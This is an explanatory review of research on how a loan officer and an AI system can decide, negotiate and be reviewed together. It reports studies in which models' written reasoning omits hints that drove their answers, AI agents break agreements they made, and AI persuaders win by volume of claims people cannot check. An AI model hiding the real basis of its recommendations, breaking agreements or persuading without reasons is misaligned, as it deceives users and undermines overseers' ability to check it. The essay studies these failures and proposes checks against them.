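The discussions hardly moved people towards the AI's view. The median shift in their overall estimates was 8.5% of the distance to the AI's estimate, compared with 54% for people who saw an explained recommendation. This was partly sensible, given how often the AI was wrong. But GPT-3.5 was a weak partner by current standards, and 10 of the 48 complained that it failed to consider their reasoning. A current model would respond much better to a person's reasons, but it would also be more persuasive when it was wrong.

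### Rewarding a good argument

The update formula has a more basic problem that a better language model would not fix. GPT-3.5 scored each argument on nine criteria, including clarity, logic, depth and credibility. These describe how well someone argues, and a model that sees only the text can't check whether the argument is true. If a bank used this formula, an officer who gave a clear and detailed account of a contract that doesn't exist could greatly influence the system, perhaps more than a colleague who had a signed contract but wrote only one blunt sentence.

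A person could also exploit the formula. In the example about grades, claiming −30 instead of −5 would move the AI to −8.5 with the same argument. Repetition may work too, because the formula starts from the AI's current figure. If the person made the same argument three times and it received the same score each time, the AI would go from +13 to +4, then to −0.5 and then to −2.75. However, an AI with no uncertainty would move only halfway to the person's figure even if the person had conclusive proof.

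Just over half of the deliberation group thought the AI's updates improved the experience, but 13 didn't understand why or how it had changed its figures, and 11 thought it had changed them too much. One man wondered whether his reasons had changed the AI's view or whether its designers had programmed it to give way. His question was reasonable, because the formula moves the AI at least slightly toward the participant's position for any argument that scores above zero.

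A bank could keep the discussion but replace the formula with a weight-of-evidence table in which every entry has its evidence attached. A well-made argument could still influence an entry's factor, but only if someone else can look up the evidence.

### Trading across issues

Suppose the officer and the system agree that the bank should lend but disagree about the payout date and the amount of collateral. The officer wants an early payout, so that the business can buy materials for its new contract, and she prefers to ask for little collateral. When she divides 100 points between the two terms by importance, she gives the date 70 and the collateral 30. The system applies the bank's risk rules, which favour a late payout and full collateral and give the date 30 points and the collateral 70.

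| Terms | Points for the officer | Points under the risk rules |
|---|---|---|
| Halfway on both | 50 | 50 |
| Early payout, full collateral | 70 | 70 |
| Late payout, no collateral | 30 | 30 |
| Early payout, no collateral | 100 | 0 |

If they meet halfway on both issues, each side gets 50 points. If each side gives way on the issue that matters less to it, each gets 70. They can find this trade only by discussing both issues together, because on either issue alone one side's gain is the other's loss. The benefit comes entirely from the difference in weights. If both sides weighted the issues equally, trading would give each 50, the same as meeting halfway.

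The system's points measure how well the terms satisfy the bank's rules, not anyone's welfare. The bank therefore has to decide in advance which rules are negotiable. It may be willing to trade a later payout for more collateral, but a legal minimum shouldn't be negotiable. The applicant has no column either, despite having to pledge the collateral. A deal that is good for both negotiators can still be bad for the business, so the officer should check it with the owner before accepting.

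### Showing which agreements remain possible

Good trades become harder to find as the number of issues grows. In *From Overload to Convergence* (Parmar and Silpasuwanchai, 2026), 32 people played tenants negotiating a lease with GPT-4 as the landlord. Each negotiation covered one, three, five or seven issues, with seven options per issue, and participants saw only their own payoffs.

For example, the tenant and landlord had to agree on which utilities the rent should include. The tenant's favourite option was worth 110 points to the tenant and 20 to the landlord, while the landlord's favourite was worth 5 to the tenant and 95 to the landlord. The middle option was worth 55 to the tenant and 65 to the landlord, a total of 120. The option with the highest total, 135, was worth 100 to the tenant and 35 to the landlord, but neither side could identify it from its own payoffs.

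Everyone first negotiated without help and then with a display that estimated what the landlord would accept. It had a grid with a row for each issue and a column for each option. Green shading marked options that were good enough for the tenant and that the landlord seemed likely to accept. A bar above the grid narrowed as the range of possible agreements shrank, and its position showed whom that range favoured.

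The software updates its estimates by Bayesian inference. It starts by giving all seven options on an issue the same probability, about 14%. After each offer from the landlord, it multiplies the probability of the offered option by 0.8, those of its neighbours by 0.4 and the rest by 0.1, then rescales them to add up to 100%. If the landlord first offers option 4, that option rises to 40%, options 3 and 5 rise to 20% each, and the other four fall to 5% each. If the landlord then offers option 5, options 4 and 5 together account for 85%. This description leaves out adjustments for inconsistent behaviour and for options outside the range of earlier offers. The method assumes that offers reveal what the landlord would accept, so a landlord who bluffed could skew the estimates.

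Without the display, people's payoffs did not fall as the number of issues rose to three, but they fell with five issues and again with seven. With the display, payoffs did not fall significantly. The display also brought agreements closer to the Pareto frontier, the set of deals that can't be made better for one side without becoming worse for the other. The improvement was 12.4 payoff points with seven issues but almost zero with one.

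Practice could explain some of this, because everyone used the display in the second half of the session. Parmar and Silpasuwanchai chose this order so that insights from the display wouldn't affect the unaided negotiations, but a separate group that negotiated twice without it would have shown how much people improve with practice alone. They also give conflicting accounts of whether the display made conversations shorter or longer, and list identical statistics for time pressure and confidence, so their results need checking. The experiment didn't test trades between a major issue and a minor one, such as the trade in the loan case, because every issue had the same weight.

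The limit of three issues is therefore only a rough guide, but it is easy to follow. The officer and the system could settle the minor terms by a standard rule and bargain over the two or three that matter. They also don't need software to guess each other's weights, because they work for the same bank and can write their priorities on the page, whereas a tenant and a landlord have reason to hide theirs.

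### Whether the AI should advise, coach or bargain itself

An AI system can also help by proposing trades. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compares three kinds of AI help in a game where groups of three trade coloured chips that are worth different amounts to each player. An adviser suggests a move, which the player can change. A coach comments on a move the player has drafted. A delegate makes the move itself, and the player can't veto it. All three used Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each of the 243 participants played one game with access to each kind of help, and could choose on every turn whether to use it.

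The researchers measured how much of the greatest possible gain each group achieved. Groups without AI had achieved 53.7% in an earlier study.

| Form of help | People who preferred it | Change in the group's gain | *p*, corrected for three comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 44% | +0.6 points | 1.00 |
| Coach | 15% | +2.6 points | 1.00 |
| Delegate | 19% | +8.4 points | 0.10 |

The remaining 21% preferred no AI. People who chose the adviser often mentioned staying in control, which seems to have mattered more to them than saving effort. The abstract describes the gain with the delegate as significant, but it isn't significant after the correction. The comparison also relies on groups from a different study.

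Zhu and colleagues attribute the delegate's advantage to the absence of a "human filter". Players changed 29% of the adviser's offers before submitting them, and about half of those changes made the trade smaller. After hearing from the coach, only about 30% revised their offers. But these edits can't explain much of the difference. Accepted offers that players made with the adviser's help produced an average joint gain of 3.20, compared with 3.29 for the delegate's accepted offers, and the number of accepted offers was about the same for both.

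The larger gap was between the offers people made without AI, which created 2.68 in the adviser games and 3.11 in the delegate games. The other players may have learned to propose better trades from the delegates' offers. The researchers acknowledge that the players who chose not to delegate may instead have been better bargainers to begin with. Time pressure may also have mattered, because the AI took about 10 seconds to respond in a 60-second turn, which left people less time to consider what the adviser or coach had written.

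This is weak evidence for letting an AI system settle a loan's terms alone, and doing so would leave out what only the officer knows, such as when the business has to pay its suppliers. The system could instead draft two or three complete packages, with the points for each side, and let the officer choose. Zhu and colleagues suggest another compromise, in which the AI's offer goes out unless the user vetoes it within a set time. They haven't tested it, and it would save little effort if people felt they had to check every offer.

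### Agreements that the AI loses track of

An agreement is of little use if the AI doesn't act on it. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) had pairs of AI agents play 720 games of four rounds each. The two agents shared a supply of resources, and each had private projects that needed particular combinations of them. In each round, each agent could send up to five messages before the two placed their orders separately. If their combined orders exceeded the supply of any resource, both scored nothing.

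In the games where the agents' projects conflicted most, talking raised their joint score from 18% to 63% of the best possible result. But the pairs often failed to find the best allocation, even though each model could find it alone when it had all the information.

Orders exceeded the supply in 15.7% of rounds. An AI judge found a broken agreement in 42% of those rounds. In one recurring pattern, an agent proposed a split, its partner accepted, and the agent then worked out its order without referring to its own proposal. In another, the agent noticed a more profitable order after making the deal and switched to it.

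To test whether missing information was the cause, the researchers repeated the games with one pair of models, Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, and showed both agents all the projects at the start.

| Share of rounds | Private projects | All projects visible |
|---|---|---|
| An agent misjudged the situation or its partner's aims | 37.5% | 1.0% |
| Equal split with a poor result | 5.0% | 1.7% |
| An agent broke an agreement | 14.8% | 13.8% |

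Openness almost eliminated the misunderstandings, and the agents less often divided a resource equally just because that was easy. This supports writing both sides' weights on the loan page. However, the agents broke agreements almost as often as before. When they had settled on a poor allocation they could have improved, they repeated it in 47% of cases, up from 23%.

The games involved no people, and stronger models now exist. The AI judge agreed only moderately with human raters on some labels, and Yao and colleagues couldn't fully separate losing track of a deal from deliberately breaking it. The bank can guard against both in the same way. Suppose the officer and the system agree on an early payout with full collateral, but the system then drafts a loan contract with the standard payout date. If the page records, for example, "payout on 1 March, full collateral, accepted by both", an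 ordinary program can check the contract against that entry and block it until it matches. The page should also mark earlier proposals as superseded, so that neither side goes back to one by mistake.

### Agreement won by persuasion

If the officer gives way after a long discussion, she may have learned something from the system or simply lost an argument to it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how good AI systems are at winning arguments. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it in writing with an AI or a human persuader. AI systems moved their ratings 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had helped choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win cash prizes.

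The advantage also appeared in another experiment, where people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21 pence.

The AI systems seem to have won largely by saying more. Their messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost immediately, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. A conversation with an AI contained about 37 checkable claims. Across groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasiveness very well, better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

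When the AI had to write at human length and speed, it used about 12 claims per conversation and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The experiment imposed both limits at once, so it can't show whether length or speed mattered more.

Some differences between a loan officer and these participants should protect her. She knows her subject, and the AI's advantage over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points instead of 7.0). The researchers also instructed the AI to persuade, which a bank has no reason to do, although a system whose training rewarded agreement might try to persuade her anyway.

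Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That does little to protect a loan decision, because the officer may change her mind back long after the bank has paid out the money or turned the business away.

The bank can limit the system to a few short claims per message and require each to refer to an entry on the page. It can also have the officer record her factor for every entry before the discussion starts, much as the admissions system made people set their sliders first. If her estimate then falls from 89% to 70%, she should be able to point to the entry that changed and the evidence that changed it. If no entry changed, the system has persuaded her without giving her a reason, and she should go back to her original estimate until she finds one.

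## Reviewing a decision and the reasons given for it

The officer and the system have agreed to lend, and a manager who took no part in their discussion must approve the loan. The page gives an 80% chance of repayment, and the bank requires 75%. The estimate starts from prior odds of 4, which are multiplied by 2 for the reserves, 0.25 for the late payments and 2 for the contract. Before checking these entries for mistakes, the manager should find out whether the system's recommendation depends on them. If it doesn't, he could correct the whole page and the system would still recommend the same thing for reasons he can't see.

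### Whether the decision depends on what is shown

The manager has least to check when an ordinary program computes the verdict from the page, as with a weight-of-evidence table or an argument graph. He can repeat the calculation by hand. But the program guarantees only that the verdict follows from the entries. If a language model drafted them, it may have been biased towards declining and chosen 0.25 for the late payments because that number produces this verdict. To test this, the manager can put the same payment record into several otherwise different applications and ask for the factor each time. If the model gives 0.25 to a takeaway and 0.5 to a dental practice, the factor depends on something the entry doesn't mention. The difference may be justified, but the page should then give the reason.

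Other systems use neural networks but base the decision only on concepts that people know. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues described this design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). One network reads the file and scores a fixed list of concepts, such as "pays late" and "stable income". Another network receives only those scores and makes the decision. The manager can correct a score and see how the decision changes.

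The weakness of this design is leakage, where a concept's score also carries information about something else. Suppose businesses A and B have identical payment records, but the first network scores A at 0.71 for "pays late" and B at 0.74 because B is in a district with many defaults. If the second network declines any business that scores above 0.72, the bank refuses B because of its address. The manager would have trouble noticing this, because both scores are about 0.7 and none of the concepts is about location.

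*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated leakage in a model that sorted handwritten digits into odd and even. The model used only two concepts, whether the digit was a four and whether it was a five. The scores for these concepts still helped it sort digits that were neither fours nor fives.

A bank can check for leakage by rounding every concept score to 0 or 1 and counting how many decisions change. Some changes don't indicate leakage, because rounding also removes legitimate uncertainty about borderline cases. A stricter check is to have people label the concepts in a few hundred old files. If the model's scores predict defaults much better than those labels do, the scores probably contain information beyond the concepts.

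### Written reasons and internal activity

Many language models offer only the text they write before a recommendation, without a computed verdict or a fixed list of concepts. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, do not treat this text as a record of the model's computation, and cite a 2023 experiment by Turpin and colleagues. Turpin's team arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their written reasoning gave other grounds for the choice.

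Models trained to reason at length have the same problem. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions and examined the cases where a hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%.

METR, which evaluates AI models, found a more hopeful result the same year. When a hint was too complicated for the models to use without working it out in writing, their reasoning nearly always showed them using it. So if a recommendation depends on a long cash-flow calculation, the calculation will probably appear in the system's reasoning, but an applicant's address can influence the recommendation without being mentioned. All of these models are old now, so the bank should test the one it uses.

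Researchers can also study the model's internal activity. In "Interpretability team priorities update" (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes that his team has found it hard to explain fully how a model works, and is turning to safety work that it expects to be useful within a year and a half. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are making better progress. Anthropic already uses them for some monitoring, but the team doesn't yet trust them as the main safeguard. A bank that rents a model usually can't see its internal activity. If a supplier provides such a translation, the manager should test it like any other explanation.

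### The editing test

The test for any of these systems is to change what the page says and see whether the decision changes as it should. It requires no access to the system's workings:

1. Save a copy of the page and open a new session, so that the system can't repeat its earlier answer.
2. Change one entry, and write down the probability and verdict that the page now implies.
3. Change the same fact wherever else it appears. If the contract has gone from the page but a signed copy is still attached, the system may be right to go on counting it.
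4. Run the system several times, because a language model's answers vary, and compare the average with the prediction.
5. Restore the entry and repeat the test with others, including a fact that the page treats as irrelevant.

Suppose that a language model reads the loan page and gives its own probability, and the manager gets these results.

| Change to the page | Page implies | System gives |
|---|---|---|
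| None | 80%, approve | 80%, approve |
| Delete the late payments | 94%, approve | 93%, approve |
| Delete the contract | 67%, decline | 79%, approve |
| Move the business to another district | 80%, approve | 71%, decline |

The system handles the late payments as the page says. But it barely uses the contract, which is the officer's main reason for lending, and it uses the address, which has no entry. The manager couldn't have found either problem by reading the original page, because the system's answer matched it exactly.

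He should compare probabilities as well as verdicts. Deleting the late payments leaves the verdict at "approve" whether or not the system uses them, so only the rise to 93% shows that it does. He should also make a few edits two at a time, since a system may use the contract only when there are late payments to offset.

A few successful edits are weak evidence that the system follows the page. Even if 30 randomly chosen edits all come out as predicted, the system could still depart from the page on up to about 10% of such edits, since at that rate it would pass all 30 about 4% of the time. The bank should therefore test many edits when it adopts or updates a system, and edit only the two or three most important entries on each loan. A page that passes the test is faithful to the system, but its entries can still be wrong.

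### Which layout helps people find mistakes

Once the manager knows that the entries matter, he has to find any wrong ones, and the layout affects how well he does this. Lim and colleagues compared six ways of laying out a language model's reasoning. They had GPT-5 solve arithmetic, logic and factual research problems in every format, and kept 27 that it solved correctly in all six. They then inserted a single error into some of the solutions.

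The researchers recruited 50 participants in university classes. In the part of the study about errors, each participant saw one problem in all six formats, some with an error and some without, and had to say which step was wrong, if any.

| Format | Picked the right step | False alarms on correct solutions | Votes for most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step text | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 11 |
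| Smaller problems solved in order | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 11 |
| Several solutions and a majority vote | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 0 |
| Direct answer | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 3 |
| Plan, then solution | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 13 |
| General template, then solution | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 7 |

Plain step-by-step text was the best format for locating errors, and people also found it the easiest to understand. A plan followed by a solution got the most votes but was one of the worst formats for locating errors.

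The counts are small, however. The gap in false alarms between these two formats is only three responses, which could easily be chance. The gap in locating errors is less likely to be chance. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a *p*-value of about 0.004 for 21 of 22 against 12 of 21, though this doesn't correct for the 15 possible pairs among six formats. The percentages also leave out people who saw no error or couldn't say where it was. Counting them as failures gives 21 of 24 (88%) for plain text and 12 of 24 (50%) for the plan.

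The preference was also slight, since the plan got only two more votes than plain text. People were partly right about what helped them. The format with smaller problems solved in order got the most votes as the best for locating errors (13 of 50) and ranked second in how well people located them, although it also had the highest rate of false alarms.

Two features of the design limit how far the results apply to a loan decision. Someone who had just read a correct version of a problem could notice the altered step in the next one, so the success rates may be too high for all the formats. The solutions also averaged only about four steps, and a plan that adds clutter at that length might be useful in a solution with forty steps.

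*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) also found that people liked extra structure without benefiting from it. The study divided solutions to arithmetic problems into steps that readers could check one at a time. Each step listed its goal, premises and result, and readers could click to see which earlier steps it relied on. If they corrected a step, the software kept everything before it and had the model redo the rest.

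The 37 people who used this version gave it higher ratings for ease of use and usefulness than the 43 who read ordinary reasoning gave theirs. But they judged 62% of the answers correctly, compared with 68% in the other group, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Half of the answers were wrong, and only 13 of the 37 ever correctly identified a wrong one, compared with 24 of the 43. Schröppel suspects the length was the cause, because making each step self-contained tripled the text.

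The loan page should therefore probably be a short numbered list in the order of the calculation, with details a click away. The bank can test a layout by planting one error in each of twenty old loan pages, mixing them with twenty correct ones, and counting how many errors the managers find and how many they report that aren't there. It should choose a layout based on these results rather than on which one the managers like.

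### When a graph helps

An argument graph shows how claims connect, which is harder to show in a list. *Graphionale* (Wang, Ma et al., 2026) tested whether this helps people judge an AI's reasoning. GPT-5.4 wrote an argument for an answer to a puzzle, and the software presented it either as a graph, with different links for support and objection, or as organised text with the same content. People could read the graph but not edit it.

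Each of the 204 participants saw one presentation and one kind of puzzle. In the verbal puzzles, participants had to work out, for example, when somebody could have gone to the park, given what that person did during the rest of the day. In the visual puzzles, they had to identify the figure that completed a pattern. For each of 15 puzzles, participants gave an answer, read the AI's argument and could then change their answer. Five of the 15 arguments supported a wrong answer.

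On hard verbal puzzles, people with the graph followed wrong arguments 19.9 percentage points less often than people with text, and they replaced the AI's wrong answer with the correct one 18.2 points more often. The graph made no reliable difference on easy verbal puzzles. On visual puzzles, it was harmful at both levels of difficulty. People with the graph rejected correct arguments 18.6 points more often and were 23.3 points less likely to correct wrong ones.

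But participants rated the graph lower than text for satisfaction and usability on verbal puzzles, where it helped, and higher for satisfaction and helpfulness on visual puzzles, where it did harm. No participant saw both formats, so the ratings come from separate groups and don't show that anyone would have picked the worse format if offered both.

Wang and colleagues attribute the reversal to how well the diagram fits the problem. A verbal puzzle consists of inferences, and the graph lets the reader inspect each one separately. This makes the AI's mistakes easy to notice, which improves people's judgement but also tires and unsettles them. One participant complained that "once it gets one thing wrong it's hard to follow the logic".

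By contrast, people have to look at a picture to check an argument about it. The graph turned shapes and positions into statements, so people had to keep the pattern in mind while reading an abstract diagram. They spent 28 seconds on each visual puzzle with the graph and 37 with text, but reported more effort with the graph. Wang and colleagues think the tidy structure made people feel that they understood, and that this feeling replaced checking.

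The AI's mistakes may also have differed between the two kinds of puzzle. In a separate sample of arguments for wrong answers, the researchers found that the verbal ones mostly drew bad conclusions from correct evidence, while the visual ones often described things that weren't in the picture. A graph exposes a bad link between two claims, but it can't show that a claim is false when the evidence against it is outside the graph. On the loan page, a graph could help the manager see that the bank's own processing error undermines the objection about late payments, but he has to open the contract to find out whether it is genuine.

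The benefit on verbal puzzles is also smaller than the drop in overreliance suggests. On hard puzzles, the share of arguments that people correctly accepted or rejected rose by only 5.7 points, which wasn't quite statistically significant. Four of the ten hard arguments were wrong, and a more accurate system would produce fewer wrong arguments for the graph to help people reject. The drop in overreliance also came mainly from people who said they enjoy thinking hard. A bank could reasonably reserve the graph for disputed loans and give it to a reviewer who has time to use it.

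### Whether people can read formal rules

The manager may also have to approve a rule that software will enforce for the life of the loan. For example, the bank might pay out the second half of the loan only after the new customer's first payment. Temporal logic is a formal language for such rules. Its main operators are *always*, *eventually* and *until*, and a version called signal temporal logic (STL) adds numerical limits and time windows, such as "within 30 days".

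The rule might read "no second payout until the customer pays". In standard temporal logic, "until" also requires that the customer eventually pays, which a manager who reads the word in its ordinary English sense will miss. If the customer never pays and the bank never releases the second payout, the software will report a violation, even though the bank did what the rule intended.

Researchers have often assumed that people can check such formulas. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, looked at 25 papers that described temporal logic as interpretable and found that none had tested this on people. They then tested 62 people, 13 of them familiar with formal methods. Each participant saw a capture-the-flag map and an STL rule for a robot's movements, and had to say whether every route that satisfied the rule would win, some could lose, or no route could satisfy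 it.

Participants were right 45% of the time. Half of the rules were valid, so a person who answered "valid" every time would have averaged 50%. They approved most of the valid rules but usually also approved the ones that allowed the robot to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people stopped checking once they found one winning route.

Replacing the symbols with indented English or a decision tree didn't significantly improve accuracy, though people liked the English best. People who knew formal methods tended to score higher, but they were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. This is a problem for a review, because a confident manager who is inclined to approve will let through rules he should reject.

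Later work has tried several remedies. In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) had participants draw example routes before judging whether a rule was valid. Calling a rule valid required three routes that satisfied it and won, while calling it invalid required one that satisfied it and lost. This time there were only two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

| Condition | Accuracy | Average time |
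|---|---|---|
| No drawing required | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing, unchecked | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing, with software checking each route against the rule | 67% | 40 minutes |

Drawing roughly doubled the time without significantly improving accuracy. (The study had 55 participants, and the table leaves out four who thought aloud and eight who gave up.) The task may have encouraged people to rely on winning examples, which is misleading because three winning routes don't show that all routes win. When people wrongly approved a bad rule, most of their drawings satisfied it. They had understood the rule well enough to follow it but hadn't looked for a route that followed it and still lost. One participant had a better method, which was to imagine that the robot was "suicidal" and search for ways it could lose.

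Training is another possibility. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025), in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, built a free online tutor that generates wrong answers from known misreadings, so that each mistake reveals what the learner misunderstood. By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions and got 23% of them wrong. The most common mistake was to read an extra *always* into a formula. For example, people took "whenever the reserves are low, the owner reports" to mean that once the reserves have been low, the owner must keep reporting forever. These figures don't show whether the tutor corrects such misunderstandings.

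A language model can also translate between English and logic. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) has the model explain which part of a formula corresponds to which part of the original sentence, and discusses timeline pictures of what the formula requires. These may help, but the English version in the capture-the-flag study was no better than the symbols. Experience with code may not be enough either. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) found that programmers were bad at judging whether logical statements correctly described what a function does, and were too confident in their judgments. Its main experiment had 86 participants.

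*Intent Formalization* (2026) explains that a program can check code against a specification, but only the user knows whether the specification captures what they want. Software therefore can't take over the review, but it can find cases that the user should look at. In one evaluation, automated measures found five faulty specifications that human labellers had missed.

Hurley and colleagues suggest showing reviewers such edge cases automatically, and the bank can do this for the payout rule. The manager never has to read the formula. Software generates short loan histories and he says whether each is acceptable:

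- The customer pays in March and the bank pays the second half in April. He accepts this, and so does the formula.
- The bank pays in March and the customer pays in April. Both reject it.
- The customer never pays and the bank never pays. He accepts this, but the formula rejects it.

The last history reveals the problem with *until*. The software can find such a history by searching for one on which two plausible versions of the rule disagree. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) learns a rule from the answers to questions of this kind, but leaves a study with human users to future work. The approach looks promising, but nobody has yet shown that it beats the 65% or so that people achieve by reading.

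These results also matter for larger plans such as Ammann's thesis for Safeguarded AI, which relies on people to understand specifications while AI systems write the proofs. People in these experiments understood specifications poorly. The experiments didn't test simpler forms such as a table of factors, which may be easier to check because each entry has its own meaning and the arithmetic is familiar.

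### Reviewing after the outcome

Suppose the manager approves the loan, and eighteen months later the business has missed three repayments. This alone doesn't show that anyone made a mistake, because if the 80% estimate was accurate, we should expect one in five such loans to fail. The reviewer has to ask whether the decision was sound given the information available to the officer and the system at the time, and whether any weakness in it also affects other loans.

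After-Action Review for AI, or AAR/AI, is a procedure for such questions. Mai, Khanna and colleagues introduced it in 2020, adapting the debriefings that armies hold after an exercise. They designed it for people who assess an AI agent by watching it make a series of decisions in a strategy game. It goes roughly like this:

1. The reviewers agree on how the review will work and what situation the AI faced.
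2. They state what the AI was supposed to achieve.
3. Before they see what it did, they write down what they think should happen next.
4. They look at what it actually did.
5. They use the system's explanations to work out why.
6. They decide whether they would let the AI make this decision for them, and what they would change. They then return to step 3 for the next decision.
7. At the end, they record what went well, what went badly and what to do differently.

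In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (2022), Khanna, Dodge and colleagues compared people who assessed an agent using AAR/AI with people who assessed it without the procedure. All of them were familiar with the type of game the agent played. Those who used AAR/AI found significantly more of the agent's faults and described them more precisely. On average, they were almost six times as likely to find any particular fault.

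This large effect is the most encouraging result on review so far, but the study measured whether people found faults, not whether anyone made better decisions afterwards. Reviewers also learn the result of a game within minutes, while the result of a loan takes years, and by then they will have forgotten what they expected.

For the loan, the bank has to adapt step 3, because a reviewer who already knows about the missed repayments will tend to find warning signs everywhere. The bank should give the reviewer the original page without the outcome, mixed in with pages from loans that went well. The reviewer should write down their own probability and the entries they doubt before learning what happened.

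The reviewer can then look for the source of the failure, which determines what to correct. The contract entry may have been false, for example because the customer could cancel at any time. The entry may have been true but its factor of 2 was too generous. Something important may have been missing from the page, such as the owner's vagueness about a supplier. The bank may have set its threshold too low for the losses it can bear. Or all of this may have been reasonable and the business was unlucky, in which case nothing needs correcting.

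None of this is possible without a good record, which the bank has to create when it makes the decision.

| What to keep | What a reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|
| The page as it stood at approval, with every earlier version | See what the decision rested on and who changed what |
| The document behind each entry, and who or what supplied each number | Check whether an entry was true at the time |
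| The definitions in force, such as that of "stable income" | Avoid judging old entries by new meanings |
| Both sides' estimates from before their discussion | See who moved, and whether new evidence moved them |
| The bank's threshold and the options it rejected | Separate a mistake about facts from a choice of priorities |
| The versions and settings of the program and the AI system | Run the decision again and repeat the editing test |
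| Dated predictions, such as "first customer payment by 1 April, 85%" | Learn something long before the loan succeeds or fails |

The system's written reasoning is also worth keeping, with a note that it may not be the real basis of the recommendation. The record should leave out the system's profile of the officer to protect her privacy.

With enough records, the bank can check the factors themselves. But the records cover only loans that the bank approved, and some weak applicants were approved only because they had a new contract. The approved businesses with contracts are therefore weaker in other ways, on average, than those without, which makes a contract look less valuable than it is. Suppose 40% of the businesses that repaid had a new contract when they applied, and so did 40% of those that defaulted. The factor for a contract would seem to be 0.4 ÷ 0.4 = 1, and the officer's argument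 would seem worthless, even if a contract does make repayment more likely. The reviewer should compare businesses whose other entries gave similar odds, and include only those that the bank would have approved even without a contract.

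## Measuring whether joint decisions get better

Even with a complete record of every loan, the bank can't tell whether the shared page improves its decisions. If fewer loans fail after the officers start using it, the economy may have picked up, or the officers who volunteered to try it may have been the better ones. To find out, someone has to compare people who use the page with people who don't, on the same cases.

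### What to compare

A good trial measures accuracy in four situations:

- the officer decides alone;
- the AI system decides alone;
- the officer decides with a plain recommendation from the system;
- the officer and the system use the shared page, which holds the same information as the plain recommendation.

The page and the plain recommendation have to contain the same information. If the page lists the reserves and the late payments while the plain recommendation is only "decline", any advantage of the page may come from the extra facts.

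Researchers often don't measure the AI's accuracy alone, which can hide the fact that it would have done better without the person. Suppose a loan officer is right on 70% of loans, the AI on 80%, and the two together on 77%. Without the AI-alone figure, researchers would correctly report that AI help raised accuracy by seven points, but the bank would have made three more correct decisions per hundred by always following the AI. Researchers call this result augmentation, meaning that the pair beats the person alone. For synergy, the pair would also have to beat the AI alone.

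It helps to look at the loans on which the two disagree. If their errors are independent, 100 loans divide up like this:

| | System right | System wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer right | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Officer wrong | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They disagree on 38 loans, and the system is right about 24 of those. To reach 77 correct decisions, the pair must have settled 21 of the 38 correctly. Synergy would require at least 25, so the officer would have to choose the right answer more often than she would by always siding with the system. If she always chose correctly, the pair would reach 94%.

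There is less to gain from joint review if the officer and the system make the same mistakes. If the officer is right only about loans that the system also gets right, no method of settling their disagreements can raise the pair's accuracy above 80%.

### What usually happens

Most published experiments give results like those of the invented one. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled over 300 results from more than 100 experiments. They measured effects with Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. On average, human-AI pairs did worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone (*g* = −0.23). Pairs gained when the person was better than the AI and lost when the AI was better.

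That analysis mostly covered older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same researchers, covers generative AI using almost entirely different studies and reaches the same conclusion.

| | 2024 analysis | October 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Results pooled | 370 | 1,955 |
| Pair compared with the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Pair compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |
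| 95% interval for the line above | −0.39 to −0.07 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

The intervals overlap, so the lower figure for 2026 doesn't show that synergy has become rarer. That figure also comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because the other experiments didn't measure the AI alone. Both analyses are also slightly biased against synergy, because the "better of the two" is whichever scored higher in the experiment, and when the scores are close, the higher one is sometimes due to luck.

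AI agents carried out the 2026 analysis, from the search for papers to the extraction of numbers. The researchers themselves checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. The analysis covered only peer-reviewed work in English, so the AI systems studied are older than the ones a bank would use now.

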